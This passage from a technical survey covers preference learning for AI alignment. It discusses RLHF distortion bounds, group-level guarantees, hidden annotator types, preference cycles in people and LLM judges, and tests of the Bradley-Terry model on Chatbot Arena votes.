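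Later work makes RLHF look considerably better. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential distortion comes from a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference model produces. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. When the data comes from the reference model itself, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, in a representative range of KL penalties, it grows roughly as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions. A ratio of 1,000 adds a factor of only about 7.

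These results give developers a practical reason to collect comparisons on their own model's responses. Developers who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses lack this protection, and the mismatch could be extreme for long responses because their probabilities are tiny under any model.

### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

A distortion of 2.5 means that users can lose up to 60% of the available utility, not that they typically do. In the example that comes close to this limit, the best response has an average utility of only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, so missing it lowers average utility by 0.015. Users can lose more utility at a lower ratio when the utilities are larger. Suppose 46% of users get 1 from A and 0 from every other response, while the other 54% get 0 from A and 0.5 from every other response. All votes again split about evenly at $\beta=5$. The ratio is only 1.7,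 but missing A lowers average utility by 0.19.

The ratio also depends on $\beta$, which nobody can read directly from pooled votes. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value by assuming that a user picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives $\beta=4.6$ and a guarantee of about 2.3 for Nash learning. If the figure were 10%, $\beta$ would be 2.2 and the guarantee about 1.4. The repeated-choice data described earlier can't determine $\beta$, because it doesn't show how large the utility differences were.

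The analysis assumes that each user's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. It considers one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover the errors a reward model makes when it generalises from one prompt to another. Measuring distortion on real preference data would require knowing people's utilities, which comparisons don't record, so researchers have to use ratings as a substitute.

### Guarantees for groups

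A policy can have high average utility and still serve one group of users badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to systems that can use information about the user to tailor their responses. Suppose half of all users want only response A and half want only B. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that uses each user's group can give 1.

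Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a mix of responses for each group and combines the mixes when a user belongs to several groups. Each new comparison updates the mix for every group the user belongs to. With enough data, GLHF achieves the distortion bound in the table above for every group, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL constraint permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Each group's error depends on the number of comparisons from that group, so small groups need a larger dataset overall.

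The closest thing to a real test used data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues analysed ratings from 3,369 participants. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and formed six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each policy was a mix of coffees with a KL divergence of at most 0.5 from an equal mix.

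| Policy | Worst group's distortion, coffee ratings | Worst group's distortion, LLM ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal mix, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

These figures are for comparisons that always follow the ratings, with ties broken at random. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, because the bound becomes infinite without noise. With simulated noise at $\beta=4$, Nash learning's worst-group figure for coffee was 1.27, well below the worst-case bound of 2.07 for a whole population at that noise level. But the KL limit kept every policy fairly close to an equal mix, which scored only 1.12, so there was little room for a large loss.

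The coffee result also shows that an improvement for the population can hurt some groups. Nash learning raised average utility compared with the equal mix but lowered it for several groups, which is why its worst-group figure is higher.

The ratings in the second column come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, so they are not evidence about people. Neither study used human votes on model responses. Groups based on demographics may also help less for such votes, since HUMAINE found that age, country and similar traits barely predict individual votes. GLHF's stronger guarantee requires groups whose members want the same thing.

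### Why anonymous votes can't reveal types of annotator

Developers who don't know which groups matter can't, in general, discover them from anonymous pairwise votes, even with unlimited votes. Suppose half of annotators give responses A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. The first half prefers A to B 88% of the time and the second half 12%, so the pooled rate is 50%. The pooled rate for every other pair is also 50%. A population indifferent between the three responses would produce the same data.

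The logistic curve is symmetric, so opposite preferences always cancel exactly in a pairwise vote. They don't cancel when people choose among three responses:

| What researchers record | Two opposed groups | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| B beats C | 50% | 50% |
| One person's two votes, A against B and B against C, point the same way | 79% | 50% |
| B is the favourite of the three | 12% | 33% |

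Two votes from the same person reveal the groups because someone who prefers A to B will probably also prefer B to C. Asking each person to choose once among all three also reveals them, since neither group likes B best. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show that, in general, pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify hidden types of annotator, but rankings of three or more responses can be.

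Extra comparisons from the same user help only if the training method uses the link between them. Gölz and colleagues show that when each user makes two or more comparisons, their lower bound no longer applies to every possible method, but it still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, which pool the votes. Developers usually split a ranking into separate pairs, which also discards the link. Community Alignment has four-way choices and identifiable annotators, so it is better suited than most datasets to finding types.

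Disagreement is also harder to interpret when people are forced to choose between equally good responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement in binary labels reflects lasting differences between people, preferences that a forced choice hides, or both. Letting people declare a tie would help separate these explanations.

### Methods that model annotators

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that needs only pairs of labels from the same annotator. If $\bar d$ is the average score difference between two responses and $V$ is its variance across annotators, the pooled win rate is approximately

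$$\sigma(\bar d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$$

Standard DPO leaves out the second term. In the 60–40 example with $\beta=1$, A wins 42.3% of votes. The corrected formula predicts 42.2%, and the uncorrected one predicts 41.6%. With $\beta=5$, A wins 37.6% of votes. The corrected formula overshoots at 48.2%, but the uncorrected prediction of 15.4% is much worse. In an artificial setting with 40 possible responses and three types of user, the correction moved the trained model closer to the best one.

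Estimating $V$ is the hard part, because it requires comparing how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other, as described earlier. Datasets rarely repeat a pair, so a network has to infer $V$ from each person's votes on different pairs.

If every type of user labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can recover the average score exactly by keeping only unanimous pairs. This works because, among unanimous votes, the odds of A over B are the product of each type's odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their score differences. But the method wastes a lot of data. With five annotators who match the 60–40 example at $\beta=1$, only about 7% of pairs would get a unanimous vote. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that converges on the right model must ignore the pairs people disagree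 on. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores instead, which uses all the data but takes more compute to train.

One test of the unanimous-vote method used responses from HH-RLHF with artificial labels. The three simulated types of user preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. These gains overstate the method's efficiency, because the simulation kept drawing new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, and real annotators would have to be paid for every discarded vote.

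Other methods try to find the types automatically. Chidambaram and colleagues adapt DPO with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a model for each type. Shirali and colleagues object that this adds complexity and isn't guaranteed to find the right answer. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, 2026) use worker IDs to group workers from a dataset of Reddit summaries by their preferences, and train a reward model for each group. They report that this improves the models' win rate. Prolific's search for hidden groups in HUMAINE found no benefit, but it had very few votes per person.

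*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's preferences at deployment from a few example comparisons, rather than relying on fixed groups. It still assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that everyone's score is a weighted sum of the same known features. Anything a person cares about that the features don't capture would remain hidden context.

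| Method | Information needed beyond pairwise votes | What the test used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical DPL with cautious scores | None | Human votes under two different instructions | Preference for harmful responses fell from 25.1% to 13.4% |
| Training on unanimous votes | A vote from every type on every pair | Real responses, artificial votes | Reward-model agreement with the average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% |
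| Reward models for groups of workers | Worker IDs | Human votes on summaries | Higher win rate |
| GLHF | Group membership, in training and in use | Human coffee ratings, simulated votes | Worst-group distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning |

Of these tests, only the one on Reddit summaries used disagreement between people judging the same kind of text under the same instructions. The others show that the methods work when the researchers already know or have built in the differences they are looking for. Ordinary preference data offers much weaker signals, and a method that searches for types of people can easily mistake noise for real differences in taste. As with the Community Alignment survey, testing the result on held-back votes from the same people would guard against this.

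## Are preferences between responses transitive?

No reward model can reproduce a preference cycle, because numerical scores always put the responses in order. How serious this is depends on where the cycle comes from. A cycle in one person's preferences contradicts the assumption that each annotator has a stable score for every response. A majority can have cyclic preferences even when every individual's preferences are transitive. A sample of noisy votes can also contain cycles by chance when neither the individuals nor the majority have cyclic preferences.

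### Cycles without an inconsistent person

Three people can each have a consistent ranking and still produce a majority cycle:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, as with the three prompts in the earlier example. If a third of a large population held each ranking, every majority would be 66.7%, and collecting more votes would confirm the cycle.

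Noise produces cycles even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. In the earlier example of three responses with scores one unit apart, the win rates were 73.1% for A over B and for B over C, and 88.1% for A over C. With one independent vote per pair, the two possible cycles have these probabilities:

$$P(A\succ B,\;B\succ C,\;C\succ A)=0.731\times0.731\times0.119=6.4\%$$

$$P(B\succ A,\;C\succ B,\;A\succ C)=0.269\times0.269\times0.881=6.4\%$$

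Together they occur in 12.7% of triples. The two directions are equally common under Bradley-Terry because the odds around the loop always multiply to 1: the score differences $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$ add up to zero. A clear excess of cycles in one direction would therefore contradict the formula, but the total number of cycles usually can't. (Thurstone's model makes the directions slightly unequal, at 5.8% and 6.4%.)

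If all three responses are equally good, each vote is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, or 25%. No higher rate is possible with independent votes under strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at rate $x$, B beats C at rate $y$, and A beats C at rate $z$, the cycle rate is

$$xy(1-z)+(1-x)(1-y)z$$

When $x$ and $y$ are at least one half, this expression never increases with $z$, so it is highest when $z$ takes the lowest value the assumption allows, the larger of $x$ and $y$. If that is $x$, the expression simplifies to $x(1-x)$, which is at most 25%. Weak stochastic transitivity allows up to 50%, for example when A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time.

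More votes per pair make cycles rarer when the responses differ in quality. With five votes on each pair, the majorities in the 73.1% example form a cycle only 2.6% of the time. But if the responses are equally good, the majorities still form a cycle 25% of the time, for any odd number of votes. Cycles in a sample are therefore most common among near-ties, where they are the weakest evidence about anyone's preferences.

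### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence of cycles in individual preferences comes from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which used five gambles in which a larger prize always came with a smaller chance of winning. In a later replication with modern prizes, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. The chances of winning neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between the two extremes is hard to ignore, so the same person may choose the safer gamble when comparing those two, which completes a cycle.

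Tversky screened 18 volunteers and selected eight who seemed prone to such cycles. Each judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, and concluded that some people's preferences were cyclic.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this method can find a cycle in the choices of someone who is never inconsistent. In their example, an adviser always meets her student at whichever place is closest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches near A on Mondays, near B on Wednesdays and near C on Fridays, and each day's distances give a consistent ranking. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. The arithmetic is the same as for the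 three people above, with days in place of people. If she made each choice on a random day, one third of her triples would be cycles, more than if she had flipped coins.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition. Any ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ must put $x$ above $z$. Averaging over whatever rankings a person holds at different times gives the triangle inequality:

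$$P(x\succ y)+P(y\succ z)-P(x\succ z)\le 1$$

Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate this inequality. The inequality is much weaker for milder preferences. If the first two rates are both 73.1%, the third can be as low as 46.2%, which allows a majority cycle. The inequality rules out such a cycle only when the first two rates add up to more than 150%.

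In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants violated the inequality to some extent, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne had also found only one significant violation of Tversky's own criterion. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky in the previous 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't consider models in which a person switches between consistent rankings.

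Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 people and no screening. Each person judged every pair in each of three sets of gambles 20 times. The totals and percentages below are calculated from the published counts for each person, which are out of 200 (ten triples in each of 20 rounds).

| Gambles | Cyclic triples | Range across people | People who significantly violated the inequality |
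|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, with updated prizes | 394 of 3,600 (10.9%) | 0 to 48 of 200 | 1 of 18 |
| Cash, equal average winnings | 414 of 3,600 (11.5%) | 0 to 55 of 200 | 1 of 18 |
| Gift certificates | 97 of 3,600 (2.7%) | 0 to 24 of 200 | 0 of 18 |

The number of cyclic triples didn't reliably predict who violated the inequality. The person with 55 had no significant violation, while the two significant violations came with counts of 29 and 46. Regenwetter and colleagues note that two violations in 54 tests is no more than false alarms would produce. However, both came from the same participant. Two false alarms falling at random would do that only about 4% of the time, so that person may really have had cyclic preferences.

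Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, report that Butler and Pogrebna found cycles in 2018 using both criteria, and that Michael Birnbaum replied that changing preferences combined with errors could explain them. The paper also shows that the triangle inequality can fail for someone with one fixed ranking. A person who ranks $x$ above $y$ above $z$ might make a mistake 5% of the time on each neighbouring pair but 25% of the time on $x$ against $z$. The left side of the inequality is then $0.95+0.95-0.75=1.15$, which exceeds the limit of 1.

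Their own method uses response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The method is used to infer that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if, for any length of time after the question appears, the person chose $x$ within that time at least as often as $y$ across the repeated trials. A person who chose $x$ more often overall, but chose $y$ much faster, would fail this test. Their theorem shows that if noise averages out to zero and stronger preferences always produce faster choices, a person who actually prefers $y$ cannot pass the test, whatever the pattern of noise.

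In two existing lottery experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, the method could determine every preference around a loop of options for only 21% of loops in the first and 54% in the second. Of those, it identified 19% and 14% as genuine cycles, or very roughly 4% and 8% of all loops. However, the theorem assumes that choice rates and response times are known exactly. Participants repeated each choice only 12 to 20 times under the same conditions, so sampling error could account for some of these cycles.

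In the most frequent cycle, people repeatedly chose a slightly smaller prize with a slightly better chance of winning, then chose a much larger prize with a much worse chance, which took them back to the first gamble. Something similar could happen with responses that are each slightly shorter and slightly less complete than the last. But researchers designed these gambles to produce cycles, and changing the prizes to gift certificates cut the cycle rate by about three quarters, so there is no reason to expect the same rates for responses.

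### A test that can support transitivity

Most tests assume transitivity and check whether the data contradict it, so a test that finds no contradiction may only have too little data. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. These preferences are not transitive, but with 20 votes on each pair, a typical result is 12 to 8 in each case. A fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 flips a quarter of the time, so a test can't rule out that one of the true majorities is slightly in the other direction, which would break the cycle. The test therefore doesn't reject transitivity.

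Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting it is positive evidence that transitivity holds. For every three items, the test measures how strongly the votes contradict a cycle in each direction. The test statistic is the smallest of these measures, because the null hypothesis can't be rejected if even one cycle remains plausible. With many votes per pair, a value above 4.23 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level, regardless of the number of items.

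The number of votes this requires depends on the observed win rates. If they are 73.1%, 73.1% and 88.1%, the measure is about $0.44n$ for $n$ votes per pair, which exceeds 4.23 at about ten votes. If all three are 55%, the measure is about $0.01n$, and the test needs more than 400 votes per pair. With three votes per pair, the test can never reject, even if the votes on every pair are unanimous. MultiPref has four votes per pair, and most preference datasets have one.

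Toyoda's evidence is proofs and simulations, with no human data. The test assumes that votes are independent and that every pair gets the same number of votes, but annotators' habits can make their votes dependent, as explained in the section on repeated choices. If applied to pooled votes, the test would assess the majority's preferences. A positive result wouldn't show that individuals are consistent or support the stronger assumptions of strong stochastic transitivity or Bradley-Terry.

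### What is known about people comparing responses

None of the human datasets compared earlier includes one person's separate judgments of all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, so we can't use them to measure how often an individual's preferences form a cycle. The gamble experiments are the closest evidence here on individual cycles, but they concern a very different kind of choice.

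Researchers couldn't tell from a cycle rate alone whether people's preferences are really cyclic. If 12% of people's triples were cycles, that could be the noise that Bradley-Terry predicts for responses whose scores are one unit apart, or a mixture of clear preferences, random choices and a few real cycles. Researchers would also need people to repeat each comparison, ideally with other tasks in between. They could then estimate each person's win rates and check whether cycles in one direction were more common than noise predicts.

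Majority cycles are easier to study because researchers only need many people to rank the same responses. OpenAI's public-input dataset has such rankings, with four responses per prompt, so researchers could count majority cycles in it directly. However, with 14 people per prompt, as in the record described earlier, some majorities would be close enough for chance to reverse them.

### How often LLM judges produce cycles

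Published cycle rates for LLM judges don't all measure the same thing. For comparison, the last column below gives the rate calculated for a judge that flips a coin for each pair.

| Test | Judge | What the percentage counts | Result | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-HP-1M | GPT-4o | Triples of answers; total not reported | 4.7% | 25% to 50% |
| LFQA-HP-1M | Llama-4-Scout | Same | 12.2% | 25% to 50% |
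| LFQA-HP-1M | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same | 15.3% | 25% to 50% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions, out of 805, on which three models' responses form a cycle | 3.98% to 8.45% | 25% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 20.87% to 22.86% | 25% |
| ELSPR | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses in a cyclic group, out of seven per question | 67.96% | 96% |

The coin-flip rate for LFQA-HP-1M is uncertain because it depends on which triples Jahan and colleagues count as testable. They call a triple untestable if B beats both A and C, since the remaining comparison can't create a cycle. If their percentages leave out every triple in which the first two verdicts rule out a cycle, a judge flipping coins would produce cycles in 50% of the triples counted, instead of 25%. The reported rates would then be lower if converted to the scale used for AlpacaEval.

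Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested four sets of three models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its verdicts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences formed cycles on about 32 to 48 instructions when at least one of the three models was clearly stronger or weaker than the others, and on about 68 when all three were similar. Noise in the verdicts would produce this pattern, since it causes cycles most often when responses are nearly tied.

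GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles was close to that of coin flips for every set of models. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell which responses were better and relied on biases, such as favouring the response in a particular position. If they are right, its many cycles show that it had few stable preferences of any kind.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale well, and the ranking depended on which model they used as the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 95.0% to 96.4%. Bradley-Terry scores can therefore be a useful summary of a judge's verdicts even when those verdicts sometimes violate the Bradley-Terry model.

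The rate in *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks far worse mainly because it counts responses instead of triples. *ELSPR* draws an arrow for each verdict and counts the responses in groups where every response can reach every other by following the arrows. One odd verdict can create a large group. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that the worst beats the best, only 5 of the 35 triples are cycles (14%), but all seven responses belong to one such group, so the *ELSPR* rate is 100%.

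Ties raise the *ELSPR* rate further. When a verdict changes with the order of the responses, Yu and colleagues record a tie, which counts as arrows in both directions. A judge might prefer A to C but be unable to rank A against B or B against C. This is normal for a judge with consistent scores who can't detect small differences, but *ELSPR* counts all three responses as non-transitive.

A judge can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. Yu and colleagues filtered verdicts that contributed to cycles out of a smaller judge's training data, which reduced its average cycle rate from 64.28% to 50.50%. Its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The human labels cover only two responses per question, so they can't be used to calculate a cycle rate for comparison.

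### Language models' own preferences

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studies language models' own choices rather than their judgments of other models' responses. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four prompt wordings.

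The test of strong stochastic transitivity measured how far one win rate in each triple of items fell below the minimum implied by the other two. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 72% falls eight points short. The test averaged these shortfalls over all triples and compared the result with simulated data in which each win rate depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates.

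The real shortfalls were larger than noise alone would produce for nearly every combination of model and task, and this remained true when the prompt wording and the order were held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the driving dilemmas. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor measure of how badly a single ranking fits.

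Some violations of transitivity were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues argue that models switch between several consistent rankings. Fits that allowed up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as fits with one ranking in most cases.

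A model with one fixed ranking can still violate strong stochastic transitivity if its uncertainty is much greater for some items than for others. This is plausible for factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B was especially inconsistent about Denver's population, and 13.8% of triples involving Denver violated the condition, compared with 5.7% overall. But unequal uncertainty with symmetric noise can't explain a reversed majority like the one in the athlete example.

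These results are about language models and don't show that people violate strong stochastic transitivity. The study also fitted its several-rankings model to human votes on the driving dilemmas. Votes in the largest component (59%) tended to favor saving children and pregnant women, those in the next (26%) tended to favor saving doctors and executives, and a third component accounted for the remaining 15%. A majority cycle requires disagreement between groups like these, although having several groups doesn't guarantee one.

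### When cycles become near certain

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that majority cycles become almost unavoidable as the number of responses grows. The theorem assumes that each of $m\ge3$ annotators has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses, and that the annotators' rankings are independent random draws from the same distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. Then

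$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

If three people each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a majority cycle, or 1 in 18. If a longer list of $n$ responses is divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group has a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. With 30 responses, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%, and with 150 it is at least 94%. The true probabilities are higher, because cycles can also involve responses from different groups.

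Real preferences are less random than they would be if every ranking were equally likely. In that case, two annotators would agree on any pair of responses only half the time, but agreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, though low, was clearly above chance. The paper acknowledges that equal probabilities are often unrealistic.

A more general version gives each response a weight, which can differ between responses but must stay between two fixed positive limits. Each annotator ranks the responses by choosing a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then choosing from the remaining responses in the same way until none are left. The exponential bound still holds, but its constants depend on the limits and on the number of annotators.

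This version is more realistic, but it undermines the conclusion that reward models must fail. Under it, an annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights. If the weights all differ, the majority preferences of the whole population follow the order of the weights, so they contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from chance variation in who is on a small panel.

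For the three responses with scores one unit apart, a random panel of three people has a majority cycle 1.1% of the time. For a panel of 101, the probability is below one in a million. The theorem fixes the number of annotators and lets the number of responses grow, so many responses eventually have nearly equal weight. If a developer instead fixed the responses and recruited more annotators, the cycles would disappear.

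The theorem also sets a demanding standard, under which a reward model fails if it gets the majority preference wrong for even one pair of responses. With ten responses and three annotators ranking at random, an average of 6.7 of the 120 triples form majority cycles. Any scoring must get at least one pair wrong in each cycle, but it could still be right about most pairs. Where responses have nearly equal weights, choosing the wrong one also makes little difference on average.

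A cycle may not affect which response is best. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51% to 54%, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. A reward model can rank the fourth response first and be wrong only about the order of the other three.

Majority cycles persist in a large population only if disagreement is organised, as with the three equal groups at the start of this section. The random-ranking theorem doesn't show how common such groups are, which depends on what people disagree about. High cycle rates among LLM judges can't replace data from large groups of people ranking the same responses.

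## Does the Bradley-Terry formula fit human votes?

Preferences can be transitive and still violate the Bradley-Terry formula, because the formula also determines how win rates combine. If the better of any two responses won 60% of the time, however far apart they ranked, the formula would use the win rates between adjacent responses to wrongly predict 69% for responses two places apart.

The most direct tests use votes from Chatbot Arena, so they test the formula on win rates between models, averaged over prompts.

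### Testing predictions on held-out votes

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether any set of scores could have produced the observed win rates. The test has four steps:

1. Split the votes on each pair of models into two halves at random.
2. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the first half by maximum likelihood.
3. For each pair, take the squared difference between the win rate these scores predict and the win rate in the second half. Correct it for sampling noise and add up the results.
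4. Simulate votes that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, using 400 sets of random scores and the real number of votes per pair. Reject the formula if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The third step needs a correction because even a perfect prediction will differ from the observed rate by chance. With 100 votes on an evenly matched pair, chance adds 0.0025 to the squared difference on average, as much as a real error of five percentage points. If a model wins $Z$ of $k$ votes and the predicted rate is $q$, the test therefore uses

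$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)}-2q\,\frac{Z}{k}+q^2$$

For a true win rate of $p$, this averages exactly $(p-q)^2$.

Makur and Singh applied the test to the Arena models with the most votes, starting with five and going up to 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair and dropped pairs with fewer than 30. The share of random splits that exceeded the threshold rose from about 10% with few models to about 60% with 21. They suggest that a single set of scores works well for groups of about nine models.

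The splits all reuse the same votes, so the 60% is only the chance that one random split leads to rejection. If the formula held, that chance would average about 5% across datasets. A figure of 10% is therefore weak evidence of misfit, and 60% is much stronger evidence.

The test becomes more sensitive as models are added, so the rise from 10% to 60% doesn't show that the formula fits larger groups worse. Makur and Singh approximate the threshold as $0.75n/k$ for $n$ models with $k$ votes per pair. With 100 votes per pair, this means a typical error of roughly four to six percentage points per win rate for five models, but only two to three points for 21. A formula that was wrong by three points throughout could easily pass with five models and fail with 21.

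Position effects may also contribute. The test treats "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, but Bradley-Terry predicts the same win rate for both. A bias towards the second response as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would shift win rates between evenly matched models by about three percentage points, which alone could be enough to reject the formula. Similarly, when Makur and Singh (2024) applied an earlier test to cricket in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, the results of eight teams violated the formula over most periods, partly because of home advantage.

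### How large is the misfit?

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry formula on 1.49 million Arena votes on 129 models. They randomly swapped the two models in each comparison to remove order effects. They then used half of the votes to build extra predictors and checked whether adding these to the Bradley-Terry scores improved the fit to the other half. If the formula holds, the scores already contain everything about the two models that helps predict the vote, so extra predictors shouldn't improve the fit.

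The first set of predictors, each model's estimated score from the other half of the data, did not significantly improve the fit. A second set, which can represent cyclic patterns, did improve it (p = 0.001). Trying two sets roughly doubles the risk of a false positive, but the result is still strong evidence against an exact fit, so position effects can't be the whole explanation.

With over a million votes, a test can detect a misfit too small to matter. Tang and colleagues also measured how well several rating methods predicted each vote from the votes before it, with a lower loss meaning better predictions.

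| Method | What it assumes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Every win rate is 50% | 0.6931 |
| Elo | One score per model, logistic link | 0.6607 |
| TrueSkill | One score per model, normal link | 0.6611 |
| Elo2k | Several numbers per model, cycles possible | 0.6611 |
| Pairwise | A separate win rate for every pair | 0.6619 |

Elo, which updates Bradley-Terry scores after each vote, predicted votes at least as well as the more flexible methods. The pairwise method was at a disadvantage because it had to learn 8,256 separate win rates, one for each pair, as the votes arrived. But when Tang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry and the more flexible Elo2k to all the votes afterwards, the two still performed almost equally well.

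The differences in loss could be this small even if the formula were not exact. An error of $\delta$ in a win rate near 50% raises the average loss by about $2\delta^2$, so an error of three percentage points on every pair would add only 0.0018. The significance tests and the prediction results are both compatible with errors of a few points. Errors of that size hardly affect predictions of single votes, but they could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

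In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report a larger difference. On 244,978 Arena match-ups, Bradley-Terry predicted held-out results with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for Elo. They attribute the gap to the uneven number of match-ups between models. But both methods use the same logistic formula, so the gap reflects how each method estimates the models' scores and is not evidence that the formula is wrong.

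### Logistic or normal?

The logistic and normal links give such similar predictions that ordinary votes rarely show which fits better. The table extends the earlier example to longer chains of models, in which each model beats the next 73.1% of the time. The last column gives the number of votes needed for the difference between the two links' predictions to reach 1.96 standard errors.

| Steps between the two models | Logistic | Normal | Votes needed |
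|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% | 3,900 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 760 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 550 |

Lopsided pairs best distinguish the normal link from the logistic one, but the Arena tends to match models of similar strength. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' scores. A few careless votes can also hide the difference between the links. If 2% of votes were random clicks, the normal link's prediction would fall from 99.3% to 98.3%, almost the same as the logistic prediction.

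Makur and Singh tested both links on the Arena votes and found that each link fitted small groups of models well but larger groups worse. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, note that researchers typically prefer the logistic link because its heavier tails fit real data better and it is easier to compute. On Arena votes, however, Elo's advantage over TrueSkill was only 0.0004, and the two methods also differ in how they update scores.

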